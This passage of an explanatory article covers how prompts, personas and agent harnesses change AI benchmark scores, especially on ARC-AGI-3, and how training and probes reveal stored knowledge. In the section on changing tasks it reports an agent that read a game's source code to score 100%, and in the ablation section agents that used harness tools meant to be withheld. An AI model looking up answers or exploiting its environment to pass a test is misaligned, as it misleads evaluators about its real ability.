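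Vicuna also played a gambling game in which it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Its rewards rose with the age of its assigned role up to 20, then showed no significant change up to 60. The plateau could be a ceiling set by training, but it could also be faithful imitation, since Salewski and colleagues point out that people's mental performance levels off in adulthood too.

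*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) mainly compares giving a model a role with giving it none. The study tested 162 roles, from "lawyer" to "mother", on 2,410 MMLU questions, using nine open models from four families, all trained to follow instructions. No role did significantly better than the question alone. Most made no significant difference, some lowered the score, and none of the 162 had a significant effect on two of the Qwen2.5 models. Roles from the same field as the question did better than roles from other fields, in line with the finding on Vicuna, but only by about 0.4 percentage points. Telling the model that it was talking to a lawyer worked slightly better than telling it that it was a lawyer, which is hard to explain if the role works by supplying a lawyer's knowledge.

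Zheng and colleagues did find one large gain in accuracy, when they used the answer key to pick the best of the 162 roles for each question. But luck inflates this measure, as it does pass@k on multiple-choice questions. A real benefit would require choosing the role without the key. They trained classifiers to do this, but most methods were barely better than picking a role at random, and with the Qwen model they were worse.

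Later results are mostly similar. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites several evaluations in which roles had small or unpredictable effects on accuracy, including a 2025 Wharton School report by Basil and colleagues. It also cites two partial exceptions. Kim and colleagues improved accuracy on reasoning tasks by generating answers with and without a role for each question and choosing between them, although having a second answer to choose from may help however it was produced. In a 2026 study called PRISM, expert roles improved performance on tasks that depend on alignment, the training that fits a model's behaviour to people's wishes, but worsened it on tasks that require recalling facts.

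An expert role can make an answer look better. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compares answers to 1,140 open-ended questions with 38 expert roles. The overall differences were small, but the roles made answers seem more expert and better structured, though also less readable and less direct. They worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. If the scorer is a person or a model that rewards a professional tone, the expert role may raise the score without adding any correct facts.

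### A personality that has nothing to do with the task

Some scores fall even when the role implies no lack of skill. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave three small assistants one of two personalities. The "Thinking" prompt told the model to decide by objective logic and consistency, and the "Feeling" prompt by empathy and personal values. The next table shows the score changes, in percentage points, on school science questions (ARC-Easy), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

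| Model | Prompted personality | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thinking | −3.70 | −0.80 | −1.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Feeling | −5.65 | +0.20 | −1.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Thinking | −1.95 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Feeling | −2.00 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Thinking | −0.85 | −4.05 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Feeling | −1.35 | −3.85 | −0.23 |

Many of the score changes are tiny (0.23 points on GSM8K is three questions out of 1,300), but seventeen of the eighteen scores fell. The objective logic prompt lowered ARC-Easy scores in all three models, even though objective logic should help with school science if it has any effect.

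The scoring may account for some of this. On ARC-Easy and BoolQ, a reply without a recognisable answer counted as wrong, so a personality that only made the model chattier would have lowered its score. Qwen2.5 7B got only about 15% on the GSM8K mathematics test, where most small models solve the great majority of problems, so the scoring probably missed many correct solutions.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same personalities into the models' weights, using preferred and rejected responses. This hardly affected accuracy. Of 24 changes, 22 were smaller than 1.2 points, and the largest was a fall of 2.25 points. The contrast with prompting suggests that the extra instruction, rather than the personality, lowers accuracy. However, the two methods aren't quite comparable, because the prompts shifted the models' answers to a personality questionnaire much further than the training did.

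### Why roles lower scores more easily than they raise them

In these experiments, a role or an inferred skill level could cut a model's score by more than half, while gains over the ordinary configuration were small or absent. A simple explanation is that training sets the highest score a model can reach, and the role affects how close it gets. Suppose a model answers correctly in 80% of its serious attempts and never otherwise. If it makes a serious attempt at every question in an expert role but at only one in ten in a novice role, it will score 80% as an expert and 8% as a novice.

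| Serious attempts without a role | Score without a role | Score as expert | Score as novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | 80% | 8% |
| 20% | 16% | 80% | 8% |

With the same weights, whether changing the role mostly raises or mostly lowers the score depends on the starting point. In the first row, the expert gains 4 points and the novice loses 68, while in the second, the expert gains 64 and the novice loses 8. The larger chess model showed the same pattern. From a normal start, it gained 2.7 points when Karvonen raised the skill estimate and lost 57.7 when he lowered it. After the random opening, it gained 26.5 and lost 10.8.

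If this account is right, an expert role should have helped GPT-3 more than it helps assistant models, because post-training has already moved those models close to the first row.

Another possible explanation is that an assistant already answers at its best by default, so nearly any departure from the default does some harm, whether or not it describes somebody less skilled. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, extra characters lowered Llama 3.1's scores even though they did not describe a novice. The losses from the "Thinking" prompt also fit this explanation well. The toddler's car descriptions do not, because the loss was far too large and the descriptions were too much like a toddler's. Zheng and colleagues' results also count against a strong version of the explanation, since most of their irrelevant roles did no measurable harm. Both effects probably occur, with extra text lowering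 scores slightly and erratically, and a role that calls for poor answers lowering them a lot.

The two explanations predict different results when an assistant's score has already been lowered, for example by a prompt full of wrong answers. An expert role should restore part of the score if roles control how much of its ability the model uses, but not if roles only interfere. The experiment with random openings tested this for chess, but neither Zheng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran a comparable test on assistants. Their models are also small or several years old, so the size of either effect in the strongest models of 2026 is unknown.

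The direction of the change matters most when interpreting a test result. If a bare job title raises a score on fresh questions, the weights could do more than the first score suggested. A lower score under a childish or careless role shows only that the model can also do worse, so it is no reason to lower an estimate of what the model knows. When none of 162 roles raises the score, the tester has found a limit on what roles can do, which may be well below the limit of the weights. An expert's title, unlike a request to reason step by step, doesn't give the model extra steps in which to work out an answer.

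## Experiments that change the software and the compute around the model

The software around a model, called its harness, determines how many steps the model can take to work out an answer and how much of the earlier steps remains in its input. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for one model on the same hidden puzzle games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. By comparison, rewording a question usually lowers a strong model's score by only a few points.

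### One game, turn by turn

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. As the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The board is a 64-by-64 grid, and each game has several levels. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing models from companies that agree not to retain the data.

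A language model only produces text, so the harness has to turn boards into prompts and replies into moves. In ARC Prize's own harness, as OpenAI found it in July 2026, a turn went roughly like this:

1. The harness puts the current board into the prompt as text, with the level number and a record of earlier turns.
2. The model reasons privately, then names one action, such as "ACTION1" or a click on a particular cell. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness tries again if a structured reply is invalid.
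3. The harness passes the action to the game and receives the next board.
4. It adds the move and a brief note to the record, and discards the private reasoning.
5. If the record has grown beyond 175,000 characters, it drops the oldest messages.

The model has no other tools, because ARC Prize by default allows neither code execution nor web search. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) reports that the official rules also limit the model on each level to five times the number of actions in the human baseline.

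Steps 4 and 5 limit the model more than they appear to. A board has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters hold only about 40 boards even at one character per cell. *Schema* (2026) lists a human baseline for the public games that works out to about 94 actions per level. The model could therefore lose the beginning of a level before it reached the end, and at every turn it no longer had the reasoning behind its last move.

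*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a quite different harness, from the developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. The harness saves the current board in one file and adds every board to a log. Whenever the list of planned moves is empty, it starts the model, which can search the log, write and run small programs, and then save a new list of moves. The harness checks the list, plays the moves, records what happened, and repeats the cycle until every level is complete. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote 734 programs over the 25 public games in this way. ARC Prize tested the same weights, but here the model has a complete memory and a computer.

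### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI noticed the memory problem when GPT-5.6 Sol, then its newest model, officially scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's researchers kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which summarises a conversation that has become too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. More compute cannot explain the gain, since the better run used less. The two scores don't show how much each setting contributed.

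OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect itself. It tested GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the semi-private games at every level of reasoning effort.

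| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous numbers are the best scores in their columns, and they come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the adapter adds between 36 points (at maximum effort) and 80 points (at low effort). Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and about 3 with the adapter, so how much Astra gains from thinking longer depends on the harness. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small differences within the adapter column may be noise.

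In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so there should have been little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably comes from how the long conversation was handled. Astra also did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little reasoning. It may have done more of its thinking in visible notes when reasoning was off, and that harness keeps those notes, but ARC Prize did not test this.

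ARC Prize compares models using the Standard result because every model then faces the same interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Customers can use the adapter result to see how well the model does with features its developer already offers. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each one.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9% score and claimed that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling. Many reports then compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had done so too, and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. Astra still gains 55 points over Sol in the same configuration, so the new weights matter a great deal. ARC Prize said it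 was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

The shared interface has a drawback, however. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness tests them in a condition they were not trained for, and Harding and Sharadin's objection to identical conditions applies. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks parity may be a problem when each company uses its own settings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts this as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported. Scores on the Standard harness have kept rising. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists 70.31% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.17% for Claude Fable 5.2, though the Claude score comes from an earlier checkpoint than the released model.

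### How Claude Opus 5 went from 30% to 100%

In August 2026, NVIDIA announced that its agent system AVO "elevates Claude Opus 5 from a 30% model baseline to 100%" on ARC-AGI-3. AVO is a coding agent with a lasting memory and a separate supervisor component that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. Others repeated the claim, usually to describe what a harness can do for a fixed model.

The two numbers come from different tests. The 30% is ARC Prize's result on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation ran the model only at high reasoning effort because time was short. The 100% is NVIDIA's own result on the 25 public games, at a different reasoning setting. NVIDIA warns in its post that the two figures do not directly measure what AVO contributed. An editor's note adds that the company later changed the wording to distinguish the public games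 from the hidden ones.

Developers can practise on the public games for as long as they like, and the games may also be in training data. Either could explain the difference. Easier games probably don't explain it, since ARC Prize considers the public set the harder of the two.

NVIDIA's system was also not necessary for the result. *VISTA* (2026) reports that an earlier harness had already reached 100% with Opus 5 on the same games. Wu cites a still simpler project, arc-code, which scored 96.2% on the first attempt using Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, and an 11-line prompt, too short to contain the solutions to 25 games. Most of what the elaborate systems achieve on the public set therefore seems to need only a capable model with a memory and a computer, although no one has published the controlled comparison that would prove it.

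### Which attempt counts

An ARC-AGI-3 percentage is not the share of levels solved. For each level, the scorer divides the human baseline by the number of actions the model took and squares the result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives the formula as

level score = min(1.15, (human actions ÷ model actions)²),

and the scorer then combines the levels into a score for each game. If the human baseline is 20 actions, a model that needs 40 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 4%, although all of them solved it. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored only 48%.

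The result then depends on which actions count. Suppose a model spends 60 actions learning how a level works, then restarts and solves it in 20. Its score is about 6% if all 80 actions count and 100% if only the last attempt does.

Several of the systems near 100% use the second rule. In Wu's Kepler, the model explores a game, writes a program that simulates it, and then writes a complete solution. The harness plays this solution from the beginning without running the model, and the score covers that replay. Wu says such scores describe how well the system executes a solution after development on the public games, and are not comparable with official scores, which include the first exploration.

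The replay rule helps some models more than others. In Wu's records, GPT-5.6 Sol took 35,896 actions in the retained runs, 8,400 of them in the scored levels. The human baseline for these games totals 17,135 actions. If every action had counted and the excess had been spread evenly over the levels, Sol's score would have fallen from 96% to about 23%. If the excess had been concentrated in a few hard levels, the score would have fallen much less. Claude Opus 5 took at least 13,688 actions, including exploration, which is below the human total, so the rule probably raises its score less. These are rough calculations from totals, and Wu warns that the action counts do not cover quite the same stages.

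Choosing among several runs also raises scores. The arc-code project reached 99.3% when it could take the better of two attempts at each game. Kepler's first version rose from 97.78% to 98.30% with Opus 5 and from 93.95% to 95.51% with Sol when a second attempt could replace a poor one. This is pass@k again, with the better attempt chosen by the benchmark's own score, and a user with a new problem often has no comparable way to choose. The score from a single run can also be misleadingly high or low. When Wu reran Sol with the same configuration, its score on one game went from 47.6% to 100%.

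### When the harness supplies the ability

ARC Prize has shown how high a score a harness can produce on its own. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes the foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness", described there as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", which scored 95.3% on the public games. A month later, the foundation entered OpenClaw, a general agent with memory and code execution, which scored 5.2%. Anyone who saw only the 95.3% might have credited a language model with abilities that belonged to the people who wrote the harness.

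One can tell the two cases apart by who supplied the knowledge of the task. When the harness saves a model's reasoning and gives it back, the knowledge is the model's own and the harness adds only storage. When a developer writes a solution by hand, the developer has supplied the answer, much as if the model were asked for a sum and the prompt included "output 57".

When a model can run code, its score reflects both its training and its configuration. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets a model run its own programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The idea of searching for a path came from the weights, but the computer carried out the search without mistakes. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of model and tools, and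 points out that its human testers had no code interpreter. The distinction doesn't matter to a company that only wants the maze solved, but a researcher can't use the score to determine whether the model can plan without running code.

The source of the knowledge is often less obvious, so testers need experiments to find it. Three common experiments are removing parts of the harness, changing the model inside it, and changing the tasks.

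#### Removing parts

If the score stays the same without a part, that part was not necessary. This is hard to test with a capable agent. Wu tried to measure Kepler's contribution by running the same model on the same games with only a tool for viewing the board and a tool for acting. But Kepler's other tools were still on the same disk, and all six agents found them and either copied them or wrote short programs to run them. Wu had already published the conclusion that the harness's net advantage was about zero. He had to withdraw it because both sides of the comparison had used Kepler's tools, so the harness's contribution remains unmeasured.

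Wu's planner shows the opposite problem. The search program supplied with Kepler crashed every time an agent ran it during five rounds of testing. The fault went unnoticed because the agents wrote their own replacements and the scores stayed high. Someone who read the list of components would have credited the supplied search program with part of the success.

Some parts of the software around a model can also lower its score. When Wu added stricter rules about exploration and retries, Opus 5's score fell from 97.78% to 94.01%, partly because two rules could block the agent completely. ARC Prize (2026) reports a similar result from The Duck, a competition entry that runs a small open model. Its developers found that hand-made tools hurt performance, and they credit their gains to image input and better base models.

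Removing one part at a time can miss a contribution if two parts do the same job. For example, a model may be able to recover its plan from either its private reasoning or its notes. Each then looks unnecessary when removed alone, although removing both would ruin the run. Testers therefore also need runs with groups of related parts removed together.

A harness that improves itself during a run also gives the model more attempts, so an experiment has to control for those extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compares versions of VISTA that can rewrite their memory, or their memory, skills and tools, with a version that gets repeated attempts but keeps its harness fixed. Only an advantage over the fixed version counts as a benefit of changing the harness. The study makes this comparison for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

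#### Changing the model

If a harness contains the answers, a weak model should do nearly as well in it as a strong one. The published results on the 25 public games allow only a rough check of this, because they come from separate projects that used different reasoning settings and scoring practices, mostly with one run per game.

| Harness | What it provides | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
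| Official | Record of recent moves and notes | 13.3% | |
| OpenAI's version | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | |
| arc-code | Ordinary coding agent, 11-line prompt | 73.7% | 96.2% |
| Kepler | Checks on the model's own simulation, replay of the solution | 96.0% | 100% (Opus 5) |
| Schema | Programs that the model writes to describe the game | 96.7% | 99.2% (Fable 5), 86.1% (Opus 4.8) |
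| VISTA | Pictures of the board, memory of every picture | 98.3% | 100% (Opus 5) |

Sol's column is the clearest evidence here that a low score can be due to the configuration. The same model scored 13% and 98% on the same games, so a tester who knew only the first score would have badly underestimated what it can do with better tools.

The gap between Sol and Claude is 22.5 points in arc-code and less than 2 in VISTA. The larger harnesses may supply something that Claude has and Sol lacks. Arc-code may also suit Claude better, since Anthropic built the agent for its own models. And VISTA scores near 100% leave little room for differences, so harder games might reveal a larger gap.

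*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports an official score of 1.5% for the older Opus 4.8, the best of any model at the end of June 2026. With Schema, the model reached 86.1%. This gain does not settle whether Schema draws out the ability or supplies it, because a weaker model that succeeds may already have had the ability and lacked only the memory. Testing a weaker model is more informative when it fails, because failure shows that the harness is not sufficient without something in the stronger model's weights.

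Software repair is a less extreme case. In its comparison of benchmark settings, Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. Prompt and temperature mattered less for gpt-oss on science questions. A model that repairs software has to find the right files, edit them and run tests, all through the harness, while a science question needs only one reply.

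#### Changing the tasks

Hand-written knowledge of particular games should be useless in games that the developers have never seen. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The model could evidently read the board and send moves, so the interface was not the obstacle. In the second game, it lacked the strategy that people had written for the first.

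Astra's 99.9% passes this test, because it comes from the semi-private games and the adapter consists of general features for handling long conversations. The ability was already in the weights, at least for games of this type, and the Standard harness had hidden much of it. The 100% results for Opus 5 lack this support, because Wu developed Kepler on the same 25 games used to score it and cannot rule out that those games were in the models' training data.

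Even a new task is not a valid test if the agent can look up the answer. One of Wu's agents found the source code of the game it was playing, read all 2,172 lines and scored 100%. Its record looked better than that of an honest run, with fewer actions and no wrong predictions, and Wu had already cited the run as evidence that the harness worked. A clean rerun scored 46.91%.

Outsiders cannot use ARC Prize's hidden games, so some build their own. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 candidate games designed to differ from the public ones. Opus 5.5 solved all 112 levels it played, but the same model had written the games, so they may suit its way of thinking. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a weaker model, solved 19% of the levels in the first 22 games, compared with 28% in the public ones. The developers then made eight games easier and selected 25 of the 28, and Kimi scored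 28% on those. They had used Kimi's own results to adjust the difficulty, so the match with its public score is weak evidence of how well its abilities carry over to new games. Its earlier, lower score could equally be due to harder puzzles or unfamiliar ones, and no person has played the new games to provide a human baseline that would help tell which.

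## Experiments on what training stores and what prompts can reach

A better prompt or better software can show that a model's weights hold more than its first score suggested. But when every attempt to retrieve a fact fails, the tester cannot tell whether training never stored it or stored it in a form that none of the attempts could reach. To find out, some researchers write the training texts themselves, so they know exactly what the model has read. Others look for the fact in the model's internal states.

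### Models trained on invented biographies

If a chatbot correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have learned the answer from a biography or from a quiz page that contained the same question. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) removed this doubt by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on texts about them. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, so nobody could guess one from another. The employer determined the sixth attribute, the city of work.

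In the simplest version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then covers Princeton, MIT, communications, Meta Platforms and Menlo Park, with "she" in place of the name after the first sentence. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the model on all the biographies, hundreds of times over, until it predicts the start of each attribute in the text with more than 99% accuracy.
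2. Train it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"
3. Ask the same questions about the other half. The model has read their biographies but has seen no questions about them.

After the second step, the model correctly answered nearly all questions about the first half of the people. On the other half it averaged 9.7% accuracy, and more than half of that average came from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. A larger model, more passes through the texts and many different settings for the second step made little difference.

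So the model could recite a biography and still fail a simple question about it, because the sentences always came in the same order. By the time the model reached the employer, it had read the name, birth date, birth city, university and field of study, and it could predict the employer from all of these together. Its training never required it to connect the employer with the name alone, which is all that a question provides.

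Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this with a probe, a small classifier like those Karvonen used on his chess models. They used it to predict the employer from the model's internal state at several points in a biography. Its accuracy stayed at about 2% until the word just before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100%. Birth dates came directly after the name, which is probably why the model could answer more questions about them.

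They then rewrote the training texts without adding any facts. The next table gives the share of right answers about people from the second half.

| Biographies of each person | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five different wordings in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

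When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model can then predict it only from the name. With the texts in the last row, the probe could recover all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the model had processed the name. The order must vary for each person, because giving each person a single random order lowered the score to 4.4%.

Mixing the questions about the first half into the original training also raised the score for the second half, to 86.6% with only one biography per person. When Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote only some people's biographies, the model also answered more questions about the others. Whether a question can bring out a fact about one person therefore depends partly on how the training texts describe other people.

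These experiments used small models and artificial texts, although Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with a billion parameters and 20 million people. Many web pages describe a famous person in different words and order, much like the last row of the table. The first row is a better guide to facts that appear in only one or two places.

### The reversal curse

The order of words within a sentence can have a similar effect. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented statements about celebrities. For one group of 30 people the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another group the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each statement appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The researchers then asked the model for descriptions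 given the names, and for names given the descriptions.

| Order in training | Right answers in the same order | Right answers in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because an answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a long description than for a name.

For the first group, Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities of different names after a description. The right name was no more likely than a random one from the training data, so drawing more samples would not have helped. Training had taught GPT-3 to get from the name to the description, but this had no measurable effect in the other direction. However, the models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. If the prompt says who directed the film, a model such as GPT-4 can easily name the director.

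Something similar seems to happen with real people. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified them 79% of the time. When they then asked for the child of each parent it had identified, it succeeded in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts per question. They call this evidence tentative because they did not know GPT-4's training data and because OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold personal information. Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

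*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test also needs a valid reversal. "Alice is a doctor" does not make "Alice" the right answer to "Who is a doctor?" The tester has to use the inverse of the relation, such as "child of" for "parent of".

Later work has reduced the problem by changing how models are trained. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact, and reported much better results on reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data of a model with one billion parameters and raised its success on reversal tasks from almost zero to 50%. They argue that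 the failure is not a fundamental limit of models that read from left to right.

Researchers agree less on what a model has learned when it passes. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests that the curse arises because a model represents the same thing inconsistently, for example in one way when it reads a name and in another when it predicts it. The models designed to avoid this depended heavily on human guidance and were built for the reversal task. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that learn by filling in hidden words, a method known to help with reversal. The models succeeded only if training had explicitly required them to predict the name. Their internal states also looked more like two separate entries than one fact that works in both directions, so a model that passes in both directions may have learned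 the fact twice.

### Knowledge that shows only in internal states

For ordinary models, researchers seldom know how often a fact appeared in training, or in what form. They can still compare what a model produces with what its internal states contain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this with one definition of knowledge for both. For a given question, they take every possible pair of a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and use some method to score the answers. The model's knowledge according to that method is

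K = number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ number of all pairs.

A K of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question, but the study used one wording per question because the experiments were expensive. External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods can also use its intermediate calculations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a significantly higher average K than any external method.

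One real case is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows three sets of scores for Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters.

| Answer | Correct | Probability that the model writes it | Probability that the model calls it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
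| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" beats three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. When the model judges each answer instead, K rises to 5/8, since the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" does not count as correctly ordered. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below one half, so it rates every answer as more likely wrong than right. A perfect K therefore shows only that the right answers rank above the wrong ones, and the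 probe may still give them a low probability of being right.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open assistants on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe gave a higher K than the external methods for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

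On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one once the researchers added it to the candidates. For these questions, even pass@k with 1,000 attempts misses information that the model's internal states contain. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% for the single answer at temperature 0. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

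The definition of "hidden" requires a comparison with every possible external method, but the study tried only three. The study also reports that its instructions were not optimised and that a carefully written one might do much better. A better prompt may therefore reach some of the hidden knowledge.

### Whether the probe has learned the answers itself

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may succeed because of what it learned from them, regardless of what the model has stored. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes used the internal states of ELMo, an early language model, to label words by part of speech.

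For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels in training, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. They define a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
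|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task. But the second also memorised most of the random labels, so its score of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes, so a plain list of words and their labels is the best solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. It describes a probe that got 74.48% of them right, although the probe had appeared to learn very little by itself in other tests. Selectivity is therefore better as a warning about a particular probe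 than as a measure of what a model has learned.

Gekhman and colleagues dealt with the objection mainly by removing the test questions from the probe's training set, so that it was tested on facts it had not been trained on. Memorising who wrote one book does not help a probe work out who wrote another. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in a training question was the answer to a test question, because a probe that had memorised a couple could otherwise identify either spouse from the other.

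They also chose the training examples so that the probe would not just learn to score likely answers above unlikely ones, or to recognise questions that the model can answer. They used only questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. This makes the result on missing answers more convincing. The right answer in training was always the one the model gave at temperature 0, so a probe that only favoured likely answers would have given a low rank to one that never appeared in a thousand samples.

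A weaker form of the objection still applies, because the probe may have learned which record labels or manufacturers are often the correct answer, just as Zhong and colleagues' optimised inputs made common answers more likely. Training the same probe on a network with random weights would show how much this contributes to its accuracy.

Even a sound probe can find information that the model does not use, which is why Karvonen also changed the skill estimate inside his chess models. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) changed the weights instead. They zeroed the roughly 1% of weights in certain layers that seemed most important for one ability, then measured how much of the model's score above chance was lost. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, removing the weights for recalling facts lowered the score more than removing those for quantitative reasoning. Either the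 test depends on recall more than its name suggests, or the method does not isolate abilities very well.

### Grammar measured from outside and from inside

Hu and Frank found that a model's sentence probabilities often show more knowledge of grammar than its answers to direct questions. In 2024, He, Nie and colleagues added a probe to this comparison in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*. They trained the probe to use the model's internal state to tell good sentences, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter", from bad ones, such as "Mice was hurting a waiter".

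The experiments used three open models, each in a base and a chat version. On syntax, the probe scored 97% on average, while direct questions scored 56.1%, and guessing would score 50%. Sentence probabilities gave results between those of the probe and the direct questions.

To correct for what the probe might learn by itself, He and colleagues also trained it on random vectors in place of the internal states. If it scores r on these, the corrected score is

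raw score × (1 + (0.5 − r) ÷ 0.5).

With r = 0.5, the score does not change. With r = 0.6, a raw score of 0.90 falls to 0.72.

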